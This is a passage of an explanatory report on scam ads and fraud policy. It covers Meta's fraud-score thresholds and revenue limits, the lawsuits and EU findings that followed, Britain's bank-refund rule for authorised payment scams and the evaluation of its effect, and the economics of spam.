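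Before an ad competes for space, Meta's systems estimate the probability that the advertiser is committing fraud. Meta bans an advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%. Since 2024, it has charged higher prices to advertisers who fall below that threshold but still seem likely to be scammers. Meta calls this a "penalty bid".

The ads then enter an auction. Meta adds a "quality" value to each bid, based partly on how relevant the ad is to its intended audience, so the highest bidder doesn't always win. In Santa Clara County's example, an ad with a $2 bid and a quality value of $2 totals $4, so it can beat an ad with a $3 bid and a quality value of $0.50. If the first advertiser were a suspected scammer and the penalty took $1 off the total, the ad would lose by $3 to $3.50 unless the scammer bid more than $2.50, in which case Meta would earn more for showing it.

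Meta's staff noted that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them. The ad system learns each user's interests from their behavior, and a click on an ad for a fake investment looks much like a click on an ad for a real one. The system then predicts a stronger response to similar ads. That probably raises those ads' quality value for this user, so other scammers can reach the same person with lower bids. Exposure therefore varies widely around the average of four scam ads a day, and the people who see the most may be the most likely to fall for them.

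Santa Clara County alleges that Meta does this deliberately, according to KTVU's *Santa Clara County sues Meta, alleging tech giant profited from scam ads*. The documents Reuters described support the weaker claim that software designed to find interested customers also finds them for scammers, without anyone intending it, and that Meta's staff knew this was happening.

### What the 95% threshold implies

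The threshold rule for blocking payments also applies to banning advertisers. Meta's 95% threshold is right if wrongly banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as missing a scammer, because C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) equals 95% when C_FP is 19 times C_FN. Of 1,000 advertisers with a 90% score, about 900 would be scammers, and Meta would ban none of them.

This calculation relies on the scores being accurate. If only 80% of the advertisers who scored 95% were really scammers, the implied ratio would be 4 to 1. Inflated scores are a good reason to set a high threshold, though improving the software would be better.

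The figure of 19 also assumes that Meta must either ban an advertiser or do nothing. Higher prices are a third option, and they make a high threshold easier to defend. Suppose a penalty prevents half the harm a scammer would do, and costs an honest advertiser a tenth as much as a ban. For an advertiser with a score of 95%, the expected costs are:

- Ban: 0.05 × C_FP
- Penalty: 0.05 × 0.1 × C_FP + 0.95 × 0.5 × C_FN

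These are equal when C_FP is about 10.6 times C_FN, so with these invented numbers, the same 95% threshold implies a ratio of about 11 instead of 19.

Either ratio could reflect Meta's own costs more than the costs to everyone. Meta's users bear the scam losses, as the payments firm's customers do, so Meta has little reason to set a lower threshold. It also earns ad revenue from the scammers it misses.

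The penalty has a similar problem. Uren (2025), in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal*, called it "a two-sided incentive" because it gives scammers a reason not to place risky ads but gives Meta a reason to accept them. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests scam reports fell and ad revenue dropped slightly. If so, Meta earned less with the penalty than it would have at normal prices, but probably more than if it had banned the same advertisers. Higher prices also deter the least profitable scams first, so the scammers who take the most from each victim are the most likely to keep paying.

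Santa Clara County argues that Meta only needs to reject the ads it has identified as likely scams. That is persuasive for an advertiser scored as 90% likely to be a scammer. But if Meta rejected advertisers scored at 55%, nearly half of them would be honest, and many of those would be small businesses that depend on Facebook for customers.

### Strikes, spending limits and targets

Meta also counted how often it caught each advertiser. It flagged small advertisers for promoting financial fraud at least eight times before blocking them, according to a 2024 document. Some big spenders, known internally as "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

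The threshold rule doesn't justify such a large gap. Wrongly banning a big advertiser costs more, but a big scammer also reaches more victims, so both costs rise with spending and their ratio need not change much. The gap would make sense if Meta counted the revenue it would lose from a ban but not the money users would lose to scams. In 2024, for example, Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices. Meta charged the company more in response, and told Reuters that it later cut ties.

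Meta limited how much revenue it would lose to all of this work. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Revenue lost from blocking honest ads by mistake also counted toward the limit. Even with no mistakes, the team could have blocked less than 4% of the $3.5 billion that the riskiest scam ads brought in every six months.

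Unlike a threshold, this makes the treatment of one scammer depend on how many others the team has already caught. An advertiser who is 97% likely to be a fraudster is just as dangerous in June as in January, but by June the team may have used up its allowance. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But the manager in charge had told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails." That would discourage aggressive enforcement even if the team could sometimes get an exception.

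Meta executives' longer-term plan was to cut the share of revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Santa Clara County points out that Meta could hit targets like these just by increasing its total revenue. The table shows each share multiplied by a full year's revenue. The revenues for 2024 and 2025 are Meta's reported figures, and the later ones are projections based on 2025's growth rate of 22%.

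| Year | Planned share | Total revenue | Revenue from scams and banned goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10.1% (estimated) | $164.5 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | 7.3% | $201 billion | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | 6.0% | $246 billion | $14.7 billion |
| 2027 | 5.8% | $300 billion | $17.4 billion |

On these assumptions, Meta could meet every target and still earn more from prohibited ads in 2027 than in 2024. Revenue is an imperfect measure of the number of scams, especially when suspected scammers pay extra. Still, when a business is growing fast, a target set as a share of revenue allows much more harm than it seems to.

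### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

Meta's treatment of Chinese advertisers shows how far it could reduce scam ads when it tried. China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. These companies spent more than $18 billion on Meta's ads in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of that money went to ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

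The arrangement with Chinese advertisers made enforcement difficult. Meta sold most of these ads through 11 large agencies, which let smaller agencies use their accounts. When the software flagged an ad from one of the large agencies, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it. That could take days, long enough for a scam to reach a huge audience.

Meta set up an anti-fraud team, which cut the banned share from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. According to a document from late that year, the team was "asked to pause" after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive). Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies. By the middle of 2025, the banned share had risen to about 16%.

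Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) also quotes Stone as saying that Zuckerberg had told teams to "redouble efforts" against scams globally. Scammers might have found ways around the new checks even if the team had stayed, so its closure may not explain the whole rebound. But the earlier fall is strong evidence that Meta could halve the problem within months.

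The crackdown worked, but it was expensive. If Chinese advertising revenue was spread evenly over 2024, a fall of ten percentage points was worth about $900 million in half a year. That is nearly seven times the $135 million that Meta was prepared to lose worldwide in the next half-year, so strictly enforcing that limit would have ruled out another crackdown on this scale.

In February 2025, managers stopped trying to bring Chinese ads into line with those from other countries and aimed instead to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. That aim is very close to the definition of a tolerated harm. Stone said the decision was meant to concentrate resources on the highest-risk harms worldwide, which could be a good reason if the same staff could prevent more harm elsewhere.

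Revenue was a consideration too. In May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month, mostly under the protections Meta gave its partner agencies. When someone asked whether Meta would punish those agencies, a colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads. Stone said that these numbers weren't final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

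### Ignored reports and tidied searches

Scammers also reach people on Meta's platforms without buying ads. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that each week users filed about 100,000 valid reports of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. Meta aimed to cut that to 75%, which would have meant acting on about 25,000 a week instead of 4,000.

In one case described in the Reuters articles on the Pulitzer Prizes' site, a hacker took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. By her estimate, she and her friends reported the account more than 100 times. About a month later the account was still up, and a former colleague who trusted her called to say he had lost C$40,000.

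Meta's main evidence of improvement is that user reports of scam ads fell by 58% over 18 months. People may have seen fewer scams, or they may have stopped reporting them, as Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* suggests by citing the decline alongside the 96% figure. That figure covers reports about messages, not ads, but someone whose report about a message leads to no action has less reason to report an ad. To settle the question, Meta would need to have people check a random sample of the ads it shows, then publish the results.

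Governments' own checks can mislead them too. In 2024, Japanese regulators looked for scams by searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of ads on its platforms. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. In documents about this work, they described making problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within months, the searches found almost no scams, and a prominent legislator praised the decline. Japan did not impose the identity checks that Meta had feared.

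Stone said this wasn't misleading because the ads disappeared from Meta's platforms as well as from the library. That is true of the ads Meta deleted. But when Meta finds ads to delete by searching for the regulators' keywords, it reduces the scams in the regulators' results far more than the total number of scams, so those results are no longer a fair sample of the ads on its platforms.

### When is a fine large enough?

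Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam ads, but it earned that much from the riskiest ones in less than two months. According to a document from November 2024, this revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads", and Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that this was company policy.

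A fine that rises with the number of scams changes the platform's calculation. Taiwan told Meta to verify the identity of every advertiser and said it would fine the company $180,000 for each scam ad from an unverified one. Meta's staff worked out that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, so leaving the country would be cheaper than disobeying, and Meta complied.

Taiwan's digital ministry later said that ads for investment scams had fallen by 96% and ads for impersonation scams by 94%. In its own tests, Meta found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the markets that required it. Both could be right, because Taiwan also introduced an AI system to scan for scams and a website where citizens could report them, so verification probably accounts for only part of the improvement.

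Some of the harm also moved to other countries. Many scammers target several countries at once, and when Taiwan's rules blocked an ad, Meta's software showed it more often in the others. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way. Tighter rules in one country can therefore expose people in other countries to more scam ads, which strengthens the case for tightening the rules everywhere.

Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion a year at 2024 levels. It could have introduced the checks in any country in under six weeks. Policy staff planned to announce universal verification in 2025, but Meta's leadership cancelled the plan. Stone said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that verified advertisers now account for 70% of Meta's revenue, up from 55% in 2024.

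### Is Meta worse than other platforms?

A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, more than twice the figure for all other social platforms combined. Singapore's police reported in February 2024 that over 90% of the country's social media fraud victims had encountered the scam on Facebook or Instagram.

This is partly because Meta is so big. Its staff also estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of successful scams in the US, but Uren points out that this may include cases where criminals only used WhatsApp to talk to people they had found elsewhere. A fairer comparison would use scams per user or per ad, but according to Platformer, no platform publishes how common scams are.

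Platformer also compares how many scam ads Google and Meta removed. Google removed 415 million in 2024, while Meta had removed 134 million pieces of scam ad content by early November 2025. Fortune (2026) gives Meta's total for the whole of 2025 as more than 159 million ads. These figures are weak evidence because a company can remove more scams either by catching a larger share of them or by attracting more of them.

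The better evidence comes from studies of how scammers choose a platform. Meta's staff reviewed forums where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded in April 2025 that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business, found that TikTok was stricter and that Google required thorough identity checks. Neither finding gives a rate, but Meta had little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses in private.

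### Lawsuits and regulators since the leak

Before the leak, scam ads on Meta passed the test for quiet acceptance in an odd way, because the company's managers had privately chosen the level. People had objected, including in a letter described in NAAG's *42 State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Meta to Take Action* (2025), but they didn't know about the thresholds or the revenue limit. Now that they do, their objections can be more specific. In a letter to Zuckerberg, the bipartisan Stop Scams Caucus (2026) in the US House of Representatives criticised Meta's "enforcement thresholds" and asked for its response rate to user complaints in every year since 2020.

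The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, repeatedly citing the November article about the leaked documents (Reuters, *Meta is sued by US Virgin Islands over ads for scams*, 2025). The Consumer Federation of America sued in April 2026, and Santa Clara County followed in May. On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. It wants Meta to give up its profits from the ads and accept a court-appointed monitor (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026). Giving up those profits would remove Meta's financial incentive to let scammers through.

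Private plaintiffs have struggled in American courts. In June, a federal judge threw out a case over fraudulent real estate ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). In July, Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reported that another judge had dismissed two proposed class actions over nearly $30 million in investor losses because federal securities law barred the state claims.

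Another obstacle is Section 230, the US law that shields websites from most liability for what other people post. The Consumer Federation argues that the law doesn't give Meta "sweeping immunity", according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). Section 230 may be why Santa Clara County and Rhode Island both emphasise Meta's AI tools. If Meta's software wrote part of a scam ad, Meta would find it harder to argue that the ad was entirely someone else's speech.

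On 16 September, a German court held Meta liable in a case over fake investment ads and ordered it to disclose its revenue from them, according to The News International's *Meta hit by German court ruling over fake ads* (2026). The ads used a financial website's brand and its founder's image. The website's operator had reported nearly 260 violations, and Meta took up to 62 days to remove some of the ads. Meta disagrees with the ruling, which is open to appeal.

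Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) describes an October operation against West African scam networks with 14 other technology companies and police from ten countries. Such operations can reduce the number of people trying to place scam ads, but they don't change how sure Meta must be before it bans an advertiser.

The European Union can impose a much larger penalty than the $1 billion Meta planned for. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it had preliminarily found that Meta did not adequately assess and reduce the risk of scam ads, including ads with AI-generated imitations of public figures. The Commission found that the risk had "remained largely unchanged" over four annual reports. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according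 to an Associated Press report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). The company can still contest them before any final decision.

If the European Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion based on its 2025 revenue. The maximum fine is more than Meta earned in a year from its riskiest scam ads and more than it estimated verifying every advertiser would cost. The Commission suggests that Meta verify advertisers, improve its reporting tools and share warnings with banks, but it doesn't say how many scam ads would be acceptable after these changes.

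## Who pays for the fraud that gets through, and does changing who pays change the amount?

In the United States, the victim of a scam ad or fake phone call usually bears the loss. Britain has required banks to refund most domestic scam payments since October 2024, and the results are the best evidence so far on whether moving the loss to companies also reduces it. Fraud within Britain probably fell, perhaps by a fifth, but some of it seems to have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover.

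### Who loses the money

Americans aged 60 and over told the FBI they lost $7.75 billion to internet crime in 2025, 59% more than in 2024, according to the trade news site HousingWire. They made 20% of all complaints but suffered 37% of the losses. Their average loss was $38,500, compared with about $16,300 for all other complainants, including those who gave no age.

According to *New FBI Report*, an article from the American seniors' association AARP, older people also lost $352 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, or 39%. This is almost the same as their share of losses overall, so there is little sign so far that AI has shifted fraud towards them, despite the publicity about scams that clone grandchildren's voices.

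Older people don't seem easier to fool. In FTC data cited in *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, 51% of complainants aged 19 and under had lost money, compared with 21% of those aged 80 and over. The FTC notes that older people may be better at avoiding losses, or may just be more willing to report a scam that failed. When they do lose money, they lose more, with a median loss above $1,600 for people over 80 in 2024. An obvious reason is that a retired person may have a lifetime's savings to lose, unlike a teenager.

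A small number of very large losses matters most. More than 12,400 of the older people who complained to the FBI, about 6%, lost over $100,000 each, for a total of at least $1.24 billion. Some of these losses begin when a caller pretends to be from a bank or government agency and persuades the victim to move their savings, supposedly to protect the money. According to the FTC, combined losses among older adults who each lost more than $100,000 to such impostors rose from $55 million in 2020 to $445 million in 2024.

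These age comparisons are rough. The FTC's 2025 losses for people over and under 50 add up to only $6.6 billion of the $15.9 billion total, presumably because many people who report a fraud leave out their age.

Most victims lose small sums. The British Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) questioned 506 people who said they had fallen for an authorised payment fraud since November 2024. They were more likely than other adults to be young, male and living in a city. About 60% had lost less than £200, and only 5% had lost more than £10,000. A policy can therefore help most victims without covering most of the money lost, or the other way round.

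Half of the people surveyed agreed that the fraud had a minimal impact on them. But 49% said they trusted other people less, and about one in ten had cut spending on essentials. Of those who lost more than £1,000, 47% felt financially worse off.

Shame, or not knowing that refunds are available, can keep victims from claiming their money back. Among victims who got no refund and never asked for one, 46% didn't realise they could get the money back, 32% thought the fraud was their own fault, and 26% felt embarrassed. Refunds also repair only some of the damage, since just 51% of victims agreed that a full refund would settle the matter for them.

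### Stolen cards and tricked customers

American law treats customers whose cards are stolen very differently from customers who are tricked into sending money. Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from bank accounts. Under Regulation E, a customer who reports a lost debit card within two business days of noticing the loss owes at most $50, and one who takes longer owes at most $500. A customer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement can lose everything the thief takes from then on.

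These limits depend on who made the payment. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if somebody else initiated it without the customer's authority. The bank therefore normally has to refund a customer who was tricked into reading out a passcode that the criminal then used to move the money, but not one who was tricked into sending the money themselves.

A shopper who willingly pays a fake shop by credit card can still dispute the charge under Regulation Z if the goods don't arrive. Regulation E doesn't cover most wire transfers. People who send money abroad can cancel within 30 minutes if nobody has collected the money, but that would have done little to help Del Mastro.

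The usual defence of this distinction is that customers can prevent the frauds they take part in, and would be less careful if banks covered their losses. The first claim is weaker now that listeners can barely tell a cloned voice from a real one. Britain's experience is relevant to whether covering losses makes customers less careful.

British banks have long paid for unauthorised card fraud, and they refund almost all of it. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that card fraud fell from about 8.4p per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025. The number of cases doubled over the same period, but the average loss per card dropped to £158. Chip cards and one-time passcodes explain some of the decline, and banks had good reason to pay for them because they bore the losses.

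### What Britain changed

Before October 2024, many British banks refunded scam victims under a voluntary code. Its members refunded 68% of the money their customers lost in 2023, while most firms outside it refunded 17%. The firm that received the stolen money, often in an account a criminal had borrowed or bought, generally paid nothing.

The Payment Systems Regulator replaced the code with a compulsory rule on 7 October 2024. It covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, and works like this:

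- The firm that sent the payment must refund the customer, usually within five business days. The firm that received it then pays half.
- The refund can be up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending firm may deduct up to £100.
- The firm can refuse if the customer did not take enough care. This exception and the deduction don't apply to people whose vulnerability made it hard for them to protect themselves.
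- The customer must claim within 13 months of the payment.

The rule applies only to two British bank transfer systems, Faster Payments and CHAPS. It does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or most transfers between a person's own accounts. It would not have helped the Del Mastros, who sent cash to another country. The £85,000 cap is high enough to cover more than 99% of eligible claims in full.

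The equal split matters because the two firms can stop a fraud in different ways. The sending firm can question an unusual payment, while the receiving firm can refuse to open an account for a criminal or freeze one that suddenly receives a lot of money from strangers. Suppose again that a fraud costs 400 and a wrongful block costs 10. When the receiving firm's share of the fraud rises from nothing to 200, its decision threshold drops from 100% to 10/210, or about 4.8%.

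The same arithmetic gives the opposite result for a sending firm that already refunded every victim in full. Its share of each loss falls from 400 to 200, so its threshold rises from 2.4% to 4.8%. The split should therefore make such a firm stricter about incoming payments and, if anything, slightly less strict about outgoing ones.

The regulator chose this arrangement openly and published a forecast that it would reduce fraud by £70 million to £127 million a year. That makes British bank-transfer scams less of a quietly accepted harm, although the regulator never said how much fraud it considered tolerable.

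### Did fraud fall?

The main evidence is Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies*, commissioned by the regulator and published on 1 July 2026. The consultancy collected monthly data from 23 payment firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments, and interviewed firms, consumer groups and others. It compared the first year of the rule, October 2024 to September 2025, with April to December 2023. It treated January to September 2024 as a transition period, because firms knew the final rules by then and had begun to prepare.

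Scam losses peak every summer, so a simple average could mislead. Frontier Economics used this regression instead:

Y = a + b₁T + b₂P + summer adjustments + e

Y is the value of scams in a given month. T equals 1 in the transition months and 0 otherwise, and P equals 1 from October 2024 onwards. The adjustments are separate terms for June, July, August and September, and e is what the other terms leave unexplained. The estimate of b₂, the change after the rule began, is −£6.1 million a month, a fall of 21%, or £73 million a year. Moving the start of the transition by three months either way gave falls of between £5.5 million and £7.0 million a month.

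The result is very strong statistical evidence that the two periods differed, but it doesn't show that the rule caused the difference. The rule reached every firm at once, so there were no similar firms without it to compare against. Firms also said they had planned some of their new fraud controls anyway. Frontier Economics argues that fraud would otherwise have grown, partly because AI helps scammers, in which case the rule prevented more than £73 million of fraud. This is plausible, but better detection software could also have reduced fraud without any rule.

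There is no true control group, but firms that stood to lose more can be compared with firms that stood to lose less. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud in 2023 cut those rates by 52% to 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the biggest cut was 23%, and some made no progress. One firm outside the old code said the refund requirement was "the main driver behind the investment" in its controls, and that its losses were about 50% below forecast.

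Some of this pattern would appear even if the rule did nothing, because firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to improve in the next. But chance is unlikely to explain why all five of the worst firms more than halved their rates. For outgoing fraud, the five worst firms improved by 43% to 88%, while changes at the five best ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise. As the threshold arithmetic suggests, the incentive may have weakened a little for sending firms that already gave refunds, but five firms are too few to tell.

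A smaller problem is that the data may make the fall look slightly larger than it was. To treat all months alike, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months. But the firms supplied their data in December 2025, before victims of scams in August and September had had the full six months to report them.

### Was it worth the cost?

Victims got back 65% of all the money they lost, up from 54% before the rule. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms refunded £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of losses on the claims they judged eligible. Only 301,500 of 438,300 claims qualified, so the 65% is closer to what a new scam victim could expect to get back.

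Whether victims get their money back depends a lot on their bank. Refund rates ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, though differences in record-keeping explain some of that range. One firm refused more than a quarter of claims because the customer had not been careful enough, while others never refused a claim for that reason.

The industry's total refund costs stayed about the same, because firms saved roughly £39 million a year on scams that no longer happened and paid about £39 million more to the remaining victims. They also spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, handling claims and paperwork. For most firms, refund costs changed by less than 0.5% of revenue, but for one the change was 2.6%.

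A refund only moves a loss from a customer to a bank, so the benefit to society has to come from preventing fraud. Subtracting the extra costs from the £73 million fall leaves a net gain of £17 million to £29 million a year, assuming the rule caused the whole fall. To break even, the rule would have to have caused about 60% of the fall at the lower cost estimate, or 77% at the higher one.

These sums leave out distress. Frontier Economics estimates that there were about 34,800 fewer scams a year. If sparing someone a scam is worth even £100 on top of the money, that adds about £3.5 million a year. The sums also leave out the benefit of spreading large losses. A bank can absorb an £80,000 loss far more easily than a pensioner can, even if it eventually passes the cost on to its customers.

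The evaluation found little sign that refunds made people careless. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value for lack of care, and 0.5% because the customer had invented the scam. These rates may be low partly because carelessness and lying are hard to prove, as several firms complained. More importantly, only about a quarter of British adults had heard of the rule. People can't become careless because of a protection they don't know about, so the fear that refunds encourage carelessness hasn't been properly tested.

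### Why the banks' figures went up

Three weeks before the evaluation appeared, UK Finance published figures that seemed to show the opposite. Authorised payment fraud rose 19% in 2025, from £484.0 million to £576.4 million, and victims got 61% of it back.

The two sources assign scams to different dates. Suppose a man pays a fake broker in March 2024, believes the investment is real, and complains only in July 2025. UK Finance counts the loss in 2025, when his bank closes the claim. A count by payment date puts it in March 2024, before the rule existed. UK Finance's total also includes payments abroad and losses by larger businesses. So although that total rose in 2025, the number of people sending money to scammers may have fallen that year.

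The types of scam that grew fit this explanation fairly well. Investment and romance scams, which victims are often slow to recognise, both rose sharply.

| Type of scam | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Share returned to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | £221.5 million | +40% | 48% |
| Purchase | £118.1 million | +20% | 78% |
| Advance fee | £58.4 million | +65% | 60% |
| Fake police or bank staff | £55.5 million | −18% | 80% |
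| Invoice and mandate | £41.3 million | −4% | 48% |
| Romance | £39.2 million | +23% | 67% |
| Other impersonation | £36.9 million | −1% | 80% |
| Fake chief executive | £5.6 million | −53% | 20% |

Purchase scams fit less well, because people soon notice when a parcel doesn't arrive. To compare the two sources, Frontier Economics sorted its own data by claim date and left out investment scams. On that basis, claims were 20% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023, compared with a 21% rise in UK Finance's figures. Frontier Economics assumed that the last three months of 2025 matched the three before, while UK Finance had actual figures for the whole period.

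This shows that the sources agree about claims, but it is unclear why claims didn't reflect the 21% fall in scams, since victims report about 80% of scam losses within six months. Romance scams, which develop slowly, may be part of the reason. The rule's effect may also have been strongest at the start and then begun to fade. The number of scam payments fell from 39,600 a month in 2023 to an average of 34,700 in the rule's first year, but reached 44,600 in June 2025. Many of these were small. Some firms said that after they tightened checks on large payments, scammers told victims to split the money into several smaller ones.

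It is still unclear whether investment scams, the costliest type, have fallen. Refundee, a company that helps victims claim, found that its clients took an average of about 18 months to report them. Victims who report late may be more likely to need such a company, so the true average could be shorter. Even so, many investment scams from the rule's first year would only have been reported during 2026. In its reply to the evaluation, UK Finance (2026) fairly pointed out that data sorted by payment date give "an incomplete picture" of these scams. Frontier Economics estimates that including the cases reported late would add £18 million to the annual fall, but this assumes that those cases fell as much as the others.

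Someone who takes 18 months to notice an investment scam has also missed the 13-month deadline to claim a refund.

Losses fell for all three kinds of impersonation scam, where cloned voices should matter most. As in the United States, losses are growing in other kinds of fraud, most of all in fake investments.

### Where the fraud may have gone

Scammers can respond to the rule by using payments it doesn't cover. Consumers' losses on payments to accounts abroad were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million in 2025. That £39 million increase is more than half the size of the £73 million fall. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges grew from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since early 2023, before firms knew the final rules. Frontier Economics' totals already include many of those losses.

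Most of the people Frontier Economics interviewed thought scammers had changed their methods to avoid the new checks. Nobody can say how much of the growth in overseas payments this explains, so the evaluation's broader estimate includes the entire increase, along with the £18 million for slow cases:

£73 million + £18 million − £39 million = £52 million

Subtracting the costs of £44 million to £56 million leaves between a net loss of £4 million and a net gain of £8 million. Counting the whole £39 million is probably too harsh, and fraud might have grown without the rule. But the range shows that a modest shift to other payments could easily cancel the gains. Taiwan's checks on advertisers had a similar side effect.

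One remedy is to extend the rule to payments abroad, but a British regulator can't make a foreign bank pay its half. The sending firm would have to bear the whole refund, or the customer would have to accept a smaller one. Payment delays are easier to impose. In the regulator's survey, 83% of adults said they would accept slight delays in return for security, though people waiting for an urgent payment may feel differently.

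### Should platforms pay too?

British banks complain that they pay for frauds that begin elsewhere. According to UK Finance, 66% of authorised fraud cases in 2025 started online and another 17% started with calls or texts, but only the financial industry has to refund victims. Meta, by contrast, earned billions of dollars a year from the ads it considered riskiest.

The platforms' role is smaller when measured by money lost. The 66% of cases that began online tended to be small and accounted for 32% of losses. Calls and texts accounted for 28%, and banks couldn't identify the source of another 24%. Of the losses with a known source, about 42% began online. These figures rely on victims' accounts of where they met the scammer, which may be wrong.

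Even at 42%, the banks have a strong argument. By the time a bank sees an investment scam, the customer trusts the fake broker and is likely to ignore warnings. A platform can remove the ad before the customer sees it. In one trial, UK Finance shared intelligence with a major platform, which then detected 30% more fraudulent ads. Making banks liable for refunds doesn't give them the power to make platforms do this routinely.

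But making platforms pay a fixed share of every refund would give banks less reason to stop a payment at the last moment. If a bank at each end and a platform split the loss of 400 three ways, each would owe about 133, and the banks' thresholds for stopping the payment would rise from 4.8% to 7%. It would also be hard to charge a platform for a scam whose origin nobody can establish.

Other places have tried to avoid this by making companies pay when they breach a specific duty. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework of December 2024 covers phishing in which a criminal uses stolen login details to take the money. The bank pays if it failed to meet duties such as sending real-time alerts. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to filter scam texts as required, the phone company pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss. The framework excludes scams in which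 customers send the money themselves.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act of 2025 reaches further, requiring banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Fines can exceed A$50 million. Victims can seek compensation from a company that broke its duties, but refunds are not automatic.

Current European Union payment rules require banks to refund unauthorised payments but generally not authorised ones. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check that the payee's name matches the account. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new regulation, which will apply only after a transition period.

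| Place | Who bears the loss when the customer made the payment? | Can platforms have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually the customer | Not under the payment rules |
| Britain | The two payment firms, half each, within the rule's limits | No |
| Singapore | Usually the customer | No |
| Australia | The customer, unless a company broke its duties | Yes, if they broke their duties |
| EU, rules in force | Usually the customer | No |
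| EU, agreed in 2025 | The bank, if the scammer posed as the bank or the bank lacked required safeguards | Yes, if they knew about the fraudulent content and left it up |

Duties of this kind are fairer to a careful company, which doesn't have to pay for a fraud it could not have stopped. But they also give companies less reason to do more than the rules require. A bank or platform that has met every requirement owes no refund for the next fraud, whereas a British bank still has to pay.

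Schemes that tie payment to fault are also harder on victims. A British victim only has to show that a scam took place, and the bank needs a reason to refuse. Under a fault-based scheme, somebody has to establish which company broke which duty. Few people would go to that trouble over £200, and 36% of the British victims who never asked for a refund already said the amount was too small to bother with.

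## Why has AI-generated spam become ordinary?

Spam is unsolicited material sent in bulk. Each extra copy costs almost nothing to send, so the sender can profit even if very few people respond, while everyone else loses a little time. AI has made spam cheaper to write and harder to recognise. It has become ordinary because filters hide most of it and the rest takes up little of most people's time. Someone who loses a few seconds to a junk email has even less reason to complain than someone who loses £200 to a scam. Spam takes more time from people who have to read whatever arrives, such as magazine editors and the volunteers who maintain free software.

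### What spam earns and what it costs

The best evidence on how spam makes money is older than ChatGPT. Researchers took over part of a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals use to send spam, and altered 345 million emails advertising medicines. Blacklists blocked about three-quarters of them, and the remaining 82 million led to 28 attempted purchases, or about one for every 12 million emails sent, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012).

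*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion, about 100 times as much. Theft usually costs the victim about as much as the thief gains, so by this measure spam is far more wasteful.

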